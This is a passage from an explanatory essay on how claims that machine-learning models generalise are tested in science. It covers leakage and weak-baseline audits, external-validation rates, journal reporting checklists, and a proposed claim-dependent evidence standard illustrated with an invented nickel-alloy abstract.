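Historical models are also small. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a model of pre-1918 Polish, lists one family trained on 80 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and another model trained on 54 billion. Leading models are trained on many trillions. A historical model that fails to discover relativity may lack the size, the relevant texts or the ability to reason beyond them, and we can't tell which from the failure alone. Training a second model of the same size on a modern sample would at least show whether a model that small can handle relativity when its training data include it.

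### The organisers choose the cases

Keeping the answers secret prevents leakage but doesn't make the test cases representative. CASP's targets are proteins whose structures some laboratory wanted to determine and was able to. Proteins whose structures no experimental method can determine cannot be targets, so CASP offers no direct evidence of how well models predict them.

Some challenges cover a narrow range by design. Blopig, a blog on computational drug discovery, announced a challenge to predict how 400 compounds bind to one enzyme of the Zika virus. The challenge requires the predicted pose to be within 1.5 ångströms of the measured one, instead of the usual 2. But entrants can study public structures of the same enzyme, so a good score would support a claim about new compounds, not about new proteins.

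The Arc Institute's Virtual Cell Challenge, which began in 2025, has a similar limit because it tests models on new genes only in a cell type for which they have examples. Entrants predict how the activity of thousands of genes changes when researchers turn one gene down. They received data for 150 genes, and the final ranking used 100 others, all in one line of human embryonic stem cells. A claim to have built a "virtual cell" for any tissue would need tests on held-out tissues.

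The top score on a leaderboard is also partly luck. Suppose 100 groups enter models that each have a true success rate of 25% on 90 cases. If their errors are independent, the best group will score about 36% on average by chance. Real entries often share the same underlying model, which reduces this effect, but the winner's score is still likely to be higher than its model's true success rate. Testing the winning model on a second set of secret cases would correct this.

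Many entries come from people working with software, not from a frozen model alone. In CASP's sixteenth round, 161 of the 209 groups entered as experts, who can combine several programs and use their own judgement, and the other 48 entered as automatic servers. An expert group's score reflects both the people and the software, so someone using the software alone may do worse. A paper that claims that a model generalises should therefore cite the automatic entry.

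## How often published claims have been tested

Some researchers have sampled published papers and counted how many have a particular fault. Most looked for leakage, weak baselines or missing external tests, so only part of their evidence concerns new regimes.

### Leakage in 30 fields

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 studies in which researchers had reported errors in their own fields' use of machine learning. The studies covered 17 fields and identified 294 affected papers, and every study reported leakage.

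Kapoor and Narayanan's broad definition of leakage includes duplicates shared between training and test data, and inputs that give away the outcome, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. It also includes test sets that do not match the claim, for example when researchers test a model in one place and claim that it works elsewhere. Some of the 294 papers may therefore have made unsupported claims of generality, but the total does not show how many.

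The two researchers also keep an online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. By May 2024 it had grown to 648 affected papers, from 41 studies in 30 fields. The share of affected papers varies widely between fields, as these examples show.

| Field | Papers reviewed | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 171 | 156 (91%) |
| Clinical epidemiology | 71 | 48 (68%) |
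| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 (53%) |
| Radiology | 62 | 16 (26%) |
| Neuroimaging | 122 | 18 (15%) |

Twenty of the 41 studies state how many papers they reviewed, and together they found faults in 560 of 1,014, or 55%. This is not an estimate for science as a whole, because researchers are more likely to review a literature they already suspect. Leaving out one study, which reviewed law papers, lowers the figure to 48%.

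The total also depends on what the reviewers count as a fault. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint listed 329 affected papers, more than the published version, although it drew on only 20 studies. They counted all 62 papers in the radiology review as affected in the preprint, but 16 in their later list.

### Results after correcting the leakage

A fault in a paper's method does not always change its result, so Kapoor and Narayanan checked results in one field, civil war prediction. Of the 124 papers they found, they re-analysed the 12 that predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and these were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

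One of the four papers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a dataset with missing values already filled in, and one used inputs that were proxies for civil war. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

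All four papers appeared in leading journals, and reviewers could not have found the errors by reading the text. Most of the studies behind the 294 figure relied on the text alone, which is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan call that figure a lower bound.

Nine of the 12 papers also compared models without any measure of uncertainty. One had only 11 outbreaks of civil war in its test data, and its reported AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

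*Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* is a larger comparison, covering 95 articles on detecting schizophrenia from recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). In 41 articles, the researchers had split the data in a way that caused leakage, and in 34 they had chosen the model's inputs using the test data. Fourteen had both faults, so 61 (64%) had at least one. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without. Other differences between the studies could explain part of this gap, since most did not test the same method both with and without leakage.

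### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied a different fault, comparison with weak baselines. They searched for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that machine learning was better. The baseline was weak in 60 of those 76 (79%), doubtful in two and fair in 14.

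A fair comparison had to test the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and it had to use an efficient standard method.

The first condition matters because a standard solver can run much faster on a coarser grid. Suppose a solver takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.01%, and a neural network takes 1 second but has an error of 1%. If the solver can also reach an error of 1% in 0.1 seconds on a coarse grid, the network is 10 times slower at the same accuracy, although the original comparison makes it look 100 times faster.

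McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard method outperformed machine learning in seven, and the advantage of machine learning shrank in the other three. The table shows four of the ten.

| Problem | Citations | Published claim | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow of an incompressible fluid | 941 | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
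| Advection (transport by a flow) | 911 | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves | 230 | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, often used to find pressure | 2 | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

McGreivy and Hakim chose the ten mainly because they were highly cited and used simple shapes, and the results might differ for complicated shapes. Multiplying 79% by seven-tenths therefore doesn't show that 55% of the claims are false. The claims were also about speed, not generalisation, though a claim of generality needs a strong baseline for the same reason.

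### Missing tests in new conditions

*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, a review of models that predict wear and failure in machines, is the survey that deals most directly with new regimes. It identified 384 relevant records out of about 5,000, cut these to 212, mostly by setting a minimum journal ranking, and discussed 129 after full reading. The review found that studies "almost never" test out-of-distribution generalisation directly. Weak journals are unlikely to explain this finding, because the ranking requirement excluded them. The review does not give a number, so readers cannot compare the rate with that of other fields.

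They also found that most studies compared a complex new model with a simple one, so it is hard to separate the benefit of adding physics from that of using a larger model. In one study, the researchers had fitted the constants of their wear laws to the whole dataset before splitting it. This leaks information about the test cases through the wear laws, which checking only the neural network would not reveal.

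Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, found external validation in 239 of 6,459 machine-learning articles (3.7%) published in nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023. The share ranged from 0.9% in the *Journal of Medical Systems* to 21.8% in *Lancet Digital Health*. Of the 239 articles, 232 appeared in the last five years of the period.

This count is less reliable than it looks, because Marconi and Cabitza did not read the articles but searched their titles, abstracts and keywords for "external validation", "externally" and "external dataset". This search would miss an article that reports an external test only in its main text, and would include one that only recommends such tests. Some of the 6,459 articles, such as reviews, had no model to validate.

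Reviewers who assess each study tend to find more external tests, though still few. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Gastrointestinal Bleeding Detection in Capsule Endoscopy*, a review of models that look for bleeding in images from a swallowed camera, cites an earlier review in which 88.5% of studies lacked external validation. The other 11.5% is three times Marconi and Cabitza's figure, although the fields differ. The newer review covers 15 studies with a median accuracy of 98.5% and rates only two as having a low risk of bias in their validation. Those two studies date from 2020 or 2021, so validation does not seem to have improved since.

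### Shared datasets in chemistry and materials science

Some recent studies in chemistry and materials science audit the datasets that many papers share, instead of counting papers. A fault in a shared dataset can affect every paper that uses it.

Bradshaw, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging reaction prediction models to generalize to novel chemistry*, point out that the common benchmarks for predicting reaction products are in-distribution, whereas many real uses are not. They tested a typical model on reactions published after its training data and on reaction types it had not trained on.

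*Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) tests 13 models on a database of solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystals. The database contains many duplicates, so a model can score well on a random split by recalling old recipes. The paper also uses stricter splits that hold out whole publications, whole institutions or later years. Neural networks and tree-based models scored similarly on the weaker splits, but the neural networks were clearly better at predicting results from new institutions and later years. A random split alone would have given little reason to prefer them, so skipping the stricter tests can lead to the wrong choice of model as well as an inflated score.

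*Clever Materials* (2026) reports that in some common materials datasets, models can score well by using proxies instead of chemistry. For example, research groups specialise, so a model that recognises the group behind a sample may be able to guess the sample's properties.

### Whether untested claims are false

A survey can show how often claims are tested, but an untested claim may still be true. In materials science, for example, the neural network ALIGNN made accurate predictions for most held-out elements, so a paper that had claimed success on a new element without testing it would usually have been right. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly say that a reproducibility failure on their list means that the evidence falls short, or that the claim holds in fewer circumstances than stated.

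Surveys can also make a literature look better than it is. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rates 85 of 91 studies (93%) as having a low risk of leakage, based on the papers' descriptions of their data, but the civil war papers show that leakage may be visible only in the code. *Novel applications of machine learning and computational neuroscience models to neuroimaging* cites a stricter assessment of 244 studies of Parkinson's disease, in which only 20% met all five minimum criteria. Leakage was one of the five, so the two figures are compatible.

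The best evidence on whether claims are false comes from repeating the work, which takes much longer than reading papers. Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed 12 papers, and McGreivy and Hakim repeated the work in 10.

### Why researchers skip the tests

Some tests need a lot of computing, as the cyclone experiment did. But grouped splits need little more than a random split, so computing needs cannot explain why papers omit them. Marconi and Cabitza argue that researchers also overestimate the resources needed for external validation. They say that 100 cases from one independent hospital can be informative, and that researchers can use existing records.

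Getting those records can still be difficult, and in some fields the data do not exist. Machines rarely fail, and companies often keep their data private. A catalogue of public datasets on machine wear lists 98, including 15 on batteries and 15 on bearings. Most other types of equipment have only one or two, so somebody who studies pumps may have no second dataset to test on. The availability of data probably also explains why about half of the studies in the equipment review are about batteries or bearings.

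Researchers also make honest mistakes. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* re-examined a published model based on gene activity and concluded that leakage had probably inflated its results. The model's developers appear to have chosen the genes using all the patients, including those in the test set. The researchers who re-examined it had made the same mistake in their own validation study until a reviewer noticed it. Choosing a strong baseline is also hard, and McGreivy and Hakim say that even specialists struggle to predict which numerical method will be fastest.

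Positive results are easier to publish and attract more citations. McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of articles on solving equations with machine learning and found 232 whose abstracts mentioned results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. The articles with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

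They then looked for evidence that researchers leave out comparisons they expect to lose. They sampled 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a method that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers for these problems. Only five of the 60 abstracts (8%) mentioned relative speed, compared with 61 of the 76 abstracts (80%) from articles that claimed an advantage. The gap is large, although some of the 60 articles may have not mentioned speed for other reasons, since such networks are more useful for other tasks, such as inferring unknown quantities from data.

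If researchers skip a test because they lack the resources to run it, the untested models are probably about as good as the tested ones. If they run the test and leave out bad results, the models without a reported test are worse on average. Suppose 100 teams each publish a model, and half of the models work in a new regime. If 60 teams run the test, about 30 succeed and report it, and 30 fail and don't. Of the 70 papers without a reported test, only about 20, or 29%, have a model that works. A missing test is therefore stronger evidence of failure when the test is easy to run and the data are public, because more teams are likely to have tried it.

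## What journals require and what they could require

Journals and regulators could require researchers to run the tests they now skip, but most current rules cover only what a paper must describe. The strictest rule on a model's range applies to chemical predictions submitted to regulators, not to journal articles.

### The rule for chemicals

The OECD's member countries agreed on five principles for structure–activity models, which predict a chemical's properties from its structure. Under the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), a model for regulatory use should have a defined outcome, an unambiguous algorithm, "a defined domain of applicability", measures of its fit and predictive power, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

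The principles don't require a test outside the domain, but regulators can restrict how people use the model. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) added a checklist for single predictions, because experience had shown that a valid model can still give unacceptable ones. The assessor checks that the input is correct, the substance lies within the domain, and the prediction is reliable and suits the regulatory purpose. A company that wants to use a model on a new family of chemicals therefore has to show that the family lies inside the domain, whereas someone who takes a model from a journal article faces no such check.

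The approach depends on how well developers define the domain, and the review of thyroid models found that some don't define it at all. The 2023 framework also gives no guidance on measuring a model's accuracy on new chemicals, because its experts found no scientific consensus on how to do it.

### Checklists that journals can adopt

*REFORMS* is a checklist for any science that uses machine learning. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its 32 items, and *Science Advances* published it in 2024. The last two items, as worded by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues in *REFORMS checklist template*, bear directly on claims of generality:

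- Item 8a asks for "evidence of external validity".
- Item 8b asks for settings where the authors "do not expect the study's findings to hold".

Researchers can meet item 8a with a test on out-of-distribution data, which is advised but not required, or with an argument based on earlier literature and on how similar the settings are. Item 8b needs no new data and may be more useful in practice, since researchers have to name the conditions where their claim stops applying. Other items cover the population the claim is about, whether the data represent it, and whether the baselines are fair. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect strict adherence to every item and leave authors and referees to decide which are relevant.

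The checklist's developers also separate claims about a trained model from claims about a learning algorithm. One team built a model that forecasts a city's influenza outbreaks partly from Google search data, and hoped medical centres would use it. An external test of that model has to try it in other years without changing it. Another team built an algorithm that assigns refugees to resettlement sites, and claimed only that governments could use the approach. An external test of that algorithm can retrain it on each country's data. This distinction would have helped readers of the studies on Epic's second sepsis model, which each hospital tuned before the test.

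TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a guideline for medical models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease, whether they use regression or machine learning. It covers only how researchers report a study, so a team that never tested its model elsewhere can comply by describing what it did. *Integrating Machine Learning Standards in Disseminating Machine Learning Research* (Edmunds, Nogoy and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 26 reporting guidelines for medical AI between 2009 and 2023. One of these, *The MI-CLAIM checklist*, has an item on whether the paper shows that the training and test patients represent real clinical settings. This is useful, but a representative test set from one country doesn't support claims about another.

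### What publishers ask for

JMIR Publications, which publishes medical informatics journals, adopted CREMLS, a reporting guideline that combines several earlier checklists and includes an item on the model's evaluation on an external dataset. *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)* (El Emam, 2024) describes the publisher's policy, under which authors should follow the guideline but don't have to. JMIR does require completed checklists for randomised trials and systematic reviews. It didn't require one for machine learning because it was concerned about the burden on authors, and it planned to evaluate the benefits before considering stricter rules.

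GigaScience Press goes further, mainly on openness. When its journal *GigaScience* receives a machine-learning paper, the editors check whether the test data, code and trained model are open. They reject papers that have no prospect of reaching "bronze" (public data, models and code) in a three-level reproducibility scheme. The authors then complete a report based on DOME, a set of recommendations for machine learning in biology. Curators check that it is complete, the editor sends it to the reviewers, and it becomes public after review. Authors have to describe how they evaluated the model, for example by cross-validation, on an independent dataset or through new experiments, but they can complete the report even if they tested the model only on a random split.

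The openness rule may still do more than the report to show whether a model generalises. Other researchers can test an open model in conditions its developers never considered. Researchers also needed the code and data to find the errors in the civil war papers.

The Nature journals have begun to use their own checklist for relevant submissions, according to Edmunds and colleagues. On Nature's *Machine Learning Checklist*, authors state whether the data split mimics the intended real-world use, whether they compared the model with simple ones, and whether they tested it on "a fully independent dataset". They must complete every field but may answer "no". On a nearly identical form, the *Machine Learning Reporting Summary*, authors must give a justification if they don't state how they split the data, but only have to tick "no" if they didn't run an independent test.

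Independence is also different from novelty, because an independent dataset can cover the same conditions as the training data.

Chemistry journals have less formal guidance to draw on. Edmunds and colleagues note that fields outside medicine have fewer reporting guidelines. As an example of more general advice, they cite a set of best practices for machine learning in chemistry that *Nature Chemistry* published in 2021.

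| Rule or guideline | Status | Test outside the training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Agreed standard for regulatory use | Not required, but the developer should define the domain |
| *REFORMS* | Available for journals to adopt | Advised, with reasoned argument as an alternative |
| TRIPOD+AI | Guideline for medical papers | Reported if done |
| CREMLS at JMIR | Recommended in May 2024 | Reported if done |
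| DOME at *GigaScience* | Part of the review process | Reported if done |
| Nature's checklist | Form for relevant submissions | Yes-or-no answer on an independent dataset |

### Whether checklists change practice

Some evidence suggests that checklists improve reporting. *REFORMS* cites two systematic reviews, one of a checklist for randomised trials and one of checklists for preclinical research. El Emam cites studies that link adherence to reporting guidelines with favourable editorial decisions, more citations and publication in higher-impact journals. These links are weak evidence of an effect, because careful researchers are probably more likely both to follow a guideline and to write a good paper.

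Experiments are more informative, and El Emam cites two randomised trials in which reminding peer reviewers about the items in a reporting guideline did not make the published articles more complete. Journals that want a checklist to work should probably give it to authors, who can still change the study.

The *GigaScience* experience gives an idea of how much time reporting takes for machine-learning studies. Edmunds and colleagues surveyed corresponding authors from 54 studies and received 13 replies, all positive or neutral. Completing the report had taken respondents an hour on average. Large projects take longer, and the report on AlphaFold 2 took about eight hours. Only 24% of those surveyed replied, so less satisfied authors may not have answered. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the papers improved.

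A checklist might also lead researchers to run tests they would otherwise have skipped, but these studies measured only reporting. A journal could find out by randomly choosing which submissions are asked for a test in new conditions. Suppose 20% of papers with broad claims now include such a test, and editors hope the request would raise this to 40%. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial with about 80 such papers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A busy journal could finish the trial in a year or two.

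### Proposals from 2026

The most demanding recent proposal comes from medical informatics. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (June 2026), Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues called on leading journals to require external validation on large, independent datasets before accepting a paper. They also want tests across varied clinical settings and full reporting of calibration and uncertainty. They argue that testing a model on held-out patients from the training population, or on later but otherwise similar patients, gives little evidence of how it will perform at other hospitals.

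They add that readers should treat the reported performance as an upper bound when a model has not been externally validated. This is a sensible default but not a strict rule, because more varied patients at a second hospital can raise a model's AUC.

In 2023, Van Calster and colleagues raised a more serious problem with making external validation compulsory, which is that researchers could pick the one outside hospital where the model does well. The demand for varied settings reduces this risk, but the same requirement would apply to every paper, whatever it claimed. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients needs to test it on its own future patients, and would gain little from a test elsewhere. One external dataset is far too little for a model offered to every hospital in the world.

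Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models*, propose a lighter check of five questions for a first appraisal of models in papers that medical journals receive or publish. They list poor generalisation beyond the development population among the barriers to clinical use. Editors could adopt such questions immediately, but the questions will change little unless editors send back papers that fail them.

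### A standard that depends on the claim

A journal could avoid the problem with a uniform rule by requiring different evidence for different kinds of claim. The table below sets out such a standard, which combines the guidelines above with the results of tests in materials science, weather, medicine and simulation. No journal has adopted this standard. Each column is for one of the three kinds of claim that "generalises" can cover.

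| Minimum evidence | Claim: works on new cases of the same kind | Claim: works on new groups within the sampled range | Claim: works in conditions outside the sampled range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named range | Source, place and dates of the data | The type of group, and the range of conditions | Each variable that goes beyond the training data, and how far |
| Test | Random split, with duplicates removed first | Whole groups held out, with a score for each | A held-out regime with a random-removal control, or new measurements |
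| Error against distance | Not needed | Error against similarity to the training data | Error at several steps beyond the training range |
| Strong baseline | Best standard method, tuned with equal care | The same, plus copying the nearest training case | The same, plus any established formula or physical model |
| Several training runs | At least five random starts, with the spread | The same | The same, with the worst run as well as the average |
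| Test set used once | After the team has fixed the model | The same, with other whole groups used for tuning | The same, or dated predictions made before the outcomes exist |
| Stated limits | Populations that the data do not represent | Groups on which the model failed | The furthest condition tested |

A referee would find every sentence in the paper that claims generality, decide which column it belongs to, and check the rows. A team that couldn't fill in a column could still publish, but would have to word its claim to fit a column it could fill in.

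The requirement for several training runs matters most in new conditions, where networks that fit the training data equally well can behave very differently. Suppose a fifth of runs produce a network that fails in the new regime. A team that trains once has an 80% chance of missing the problem. The chance falls to 33% with five runs and 11% with ten. Five is therefore a low minimum, chosen because it is practical.

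To check a foundation model for contamination, the team also has to show that the pretraining data lacked the new regime, or test on outcomes that nobody had measured when pretraining ended.

### An abstract before and after

Consider this invented abstract:

> A new neural network predicts the strength of nickel alloys from composition and temperature. Trained on 12,000 measurements, it has a mean error of 30 MPa, half that of the standard method. The network generalises across compositions and temperatures and is broadly applicable to the design of high-temperature alloys.

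(MPa, or megapascals, are the usual unit of strength. Strong nickel alloys reach about 1,000.)

Suppose the full paper shows that the measurements cover 40 families of alloy at 20 to 800 °C. The team split them at random, tried 12 network designs, and reported the one with the lowest test error, from a single training run. The "standard method" used for comparison was linear regression. The evidence doesn't quite meet the standard even for new cases of the same kind, because the team used the test set 12 times and chose a weak baseline.

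The team can repair that part without any new measurements. It makes a new split, chooses the design on a separate validation set, trains the final network five times and tunes a set of boosted trees as the baseline. Suppose the network's error is now 33 MPa and that of the trees is 36. The abstract would then read:

> A new neural network predicts the strength of nickel alloys between 20 and 800 °C. For new samples from the 40 alloy families in the training data, its mean error was 33 MPa, compared with 36 MPa for boosted trees. Its accuracy for other families and above 800 °C is unknown.

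This version is true and publishable, but it will disappoint engineers looking for new high-temperature alloys, because it leaves open whether the model works for new alloy families or at high temperatures. To claim more, the team has to test the model on whole families and high temperatures held out of training.

Suppose it leaves out each family in turn and finds a mean error of 70 MPa, against 72 for the trees, with 190 for the worst family. It then retrains the network without the measurements above 650 °C, and trains a control on equally few measurements from all temperatures. All versions face the same test cases, with equal numbers in each band:

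| Test temperature | Trained on all the data | Random-removal control | Trained only below 650 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650–700 °C | 33 MPa | 35 MPa | 55 MPa |
| 700–750 °C | 35 MPa | 38 MPa | 130 MPa |
| 750–800 °C | 37 MPa | 41 MPa | 295 MPa |

The control shows that the smaller dataset explains very little of the increase. The error also more than doubles with each 50-degree step, which an average over the whole band (160 MPa) would have hidden. A plausible cause is that many nickel alloys keep their strength over a wide range of temperatures and then weaken quickly, so that the cooler data contain little sign of the decline. The final abstract would read:

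> A new neural network predicts the strength of nickel alloys between 20 and 800 °C. Its mean error was 33 MPa for new samples from alloy families in the training data and 70 MPa for families left out of training. Boosted trees had similar errors (36 and 72 MPa). Errors for individual left-out families reached 190 MPa. A version trained only on data from below 650 °C had an error of 55 MPa just above that limit and 295 MPa above 750 °C, so predictions above 800 °C are likely to be unreliable.

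"Generalises", "broadly applicable" and the claim of a large advantage over other methods are gone. Engineers now know that they could use the network to shortlist alloys from new families if they can tolerate errors of 70 MPa or more, but shouldn't use it to choose an alloy for 900 °C. The last sentence is still an inference, because the experiment tested the training method at temperatures where data exist and didn't measure the finished network's error at 900 °C.

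### Objections to the standard

There are often no data from the regime that matters most. Nobody can yet measure the climate of 2100, and some alloys are meant for furnaces hotter than any test rig can reach. A journal that required test data from such regimes would exclude some of the most useful models.

The standard, however, restricts only what researchers claim. They can hold out the most extreme conditions they have, as in the cyclone and alloy examples, and report how fast the error grows. They can also use simulations, or an argument from an established law, which *REFORMS* already accepts as evidence of external validity. Such an argument is convincing only when the law is known to hold in the new conditions, as it is for the pendulum at 90 degrees. Otherwise, researchers should say that the model's accuracy there is unknown. Sometimes a few measurements are enough, and a journal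 could reasonably ask for them where they are cheap.

The computing required is a stronger objection. In the alloy example, leaving out each of 40 families with five random starts takes 200 training runs, compared with five for a random split. Leaving out the families in ten sets of four cuts this to 50, which is easy for boosted trees or a small network but not for a large weather model, as the computing needed for the cyclone experiment showed. The standard would mostly limit the broadest claims about the largest models to well-funded groups.

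Journals can reduce this problem by accepting a removal experiment on a smaller version of the model, provided that the paper says so. They could also publish a narrow claim with an open model and invite other groups to test it in other regimes, which would spread the work and give more independent results. Small groups would still be at a disadvantage, but the present system is also unfair, because a team that spends a month on a hard test and reports a poor result competes with teams that never ran one.

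Some researchers will respond by narrowing their claims and running no further tests. The standard allows this, and the second version of the abstract shows how little rewriting it takes. But readers then don't learn whether the model generalises, even when it would have passed the tests, as ALIGNN did on most left-out elements. Editors would also have to stop favouring broad claims, or authors who narrow theirs will lose out to those who get around the rules. A careful abstract also doesn't guarantee careful publicity, as the press release about record-breaking weather showed.

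Researchers could also game any fixed requirement. They could hold out a group of materials that is easy to predict, such as those with a particular crystal symmetry, and call this a test on new materials. They could also try several regimes and report the best. If a model works in half of all possible held-out regimes, a team that tries three at random has an 88% chance of at least one success. Referees can't tell from the text how many times a team used its test set.

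Requiring a score for every group makes it harder for authors to hide that they chose an easy one. Having someone else choose the test is a better protection. A referee could name the held-out regime after the authors have submitted their code, and the editor could ask for the result before deciding. This would work for small models with open data, where a rerun takes hours or days. For popular tasks, an independent organiser could hold secret test data, as CASP does for proteins. Both arrangements add work for people who already review for free, so journals would probably have to reserve them for papers whose main claim is generality.
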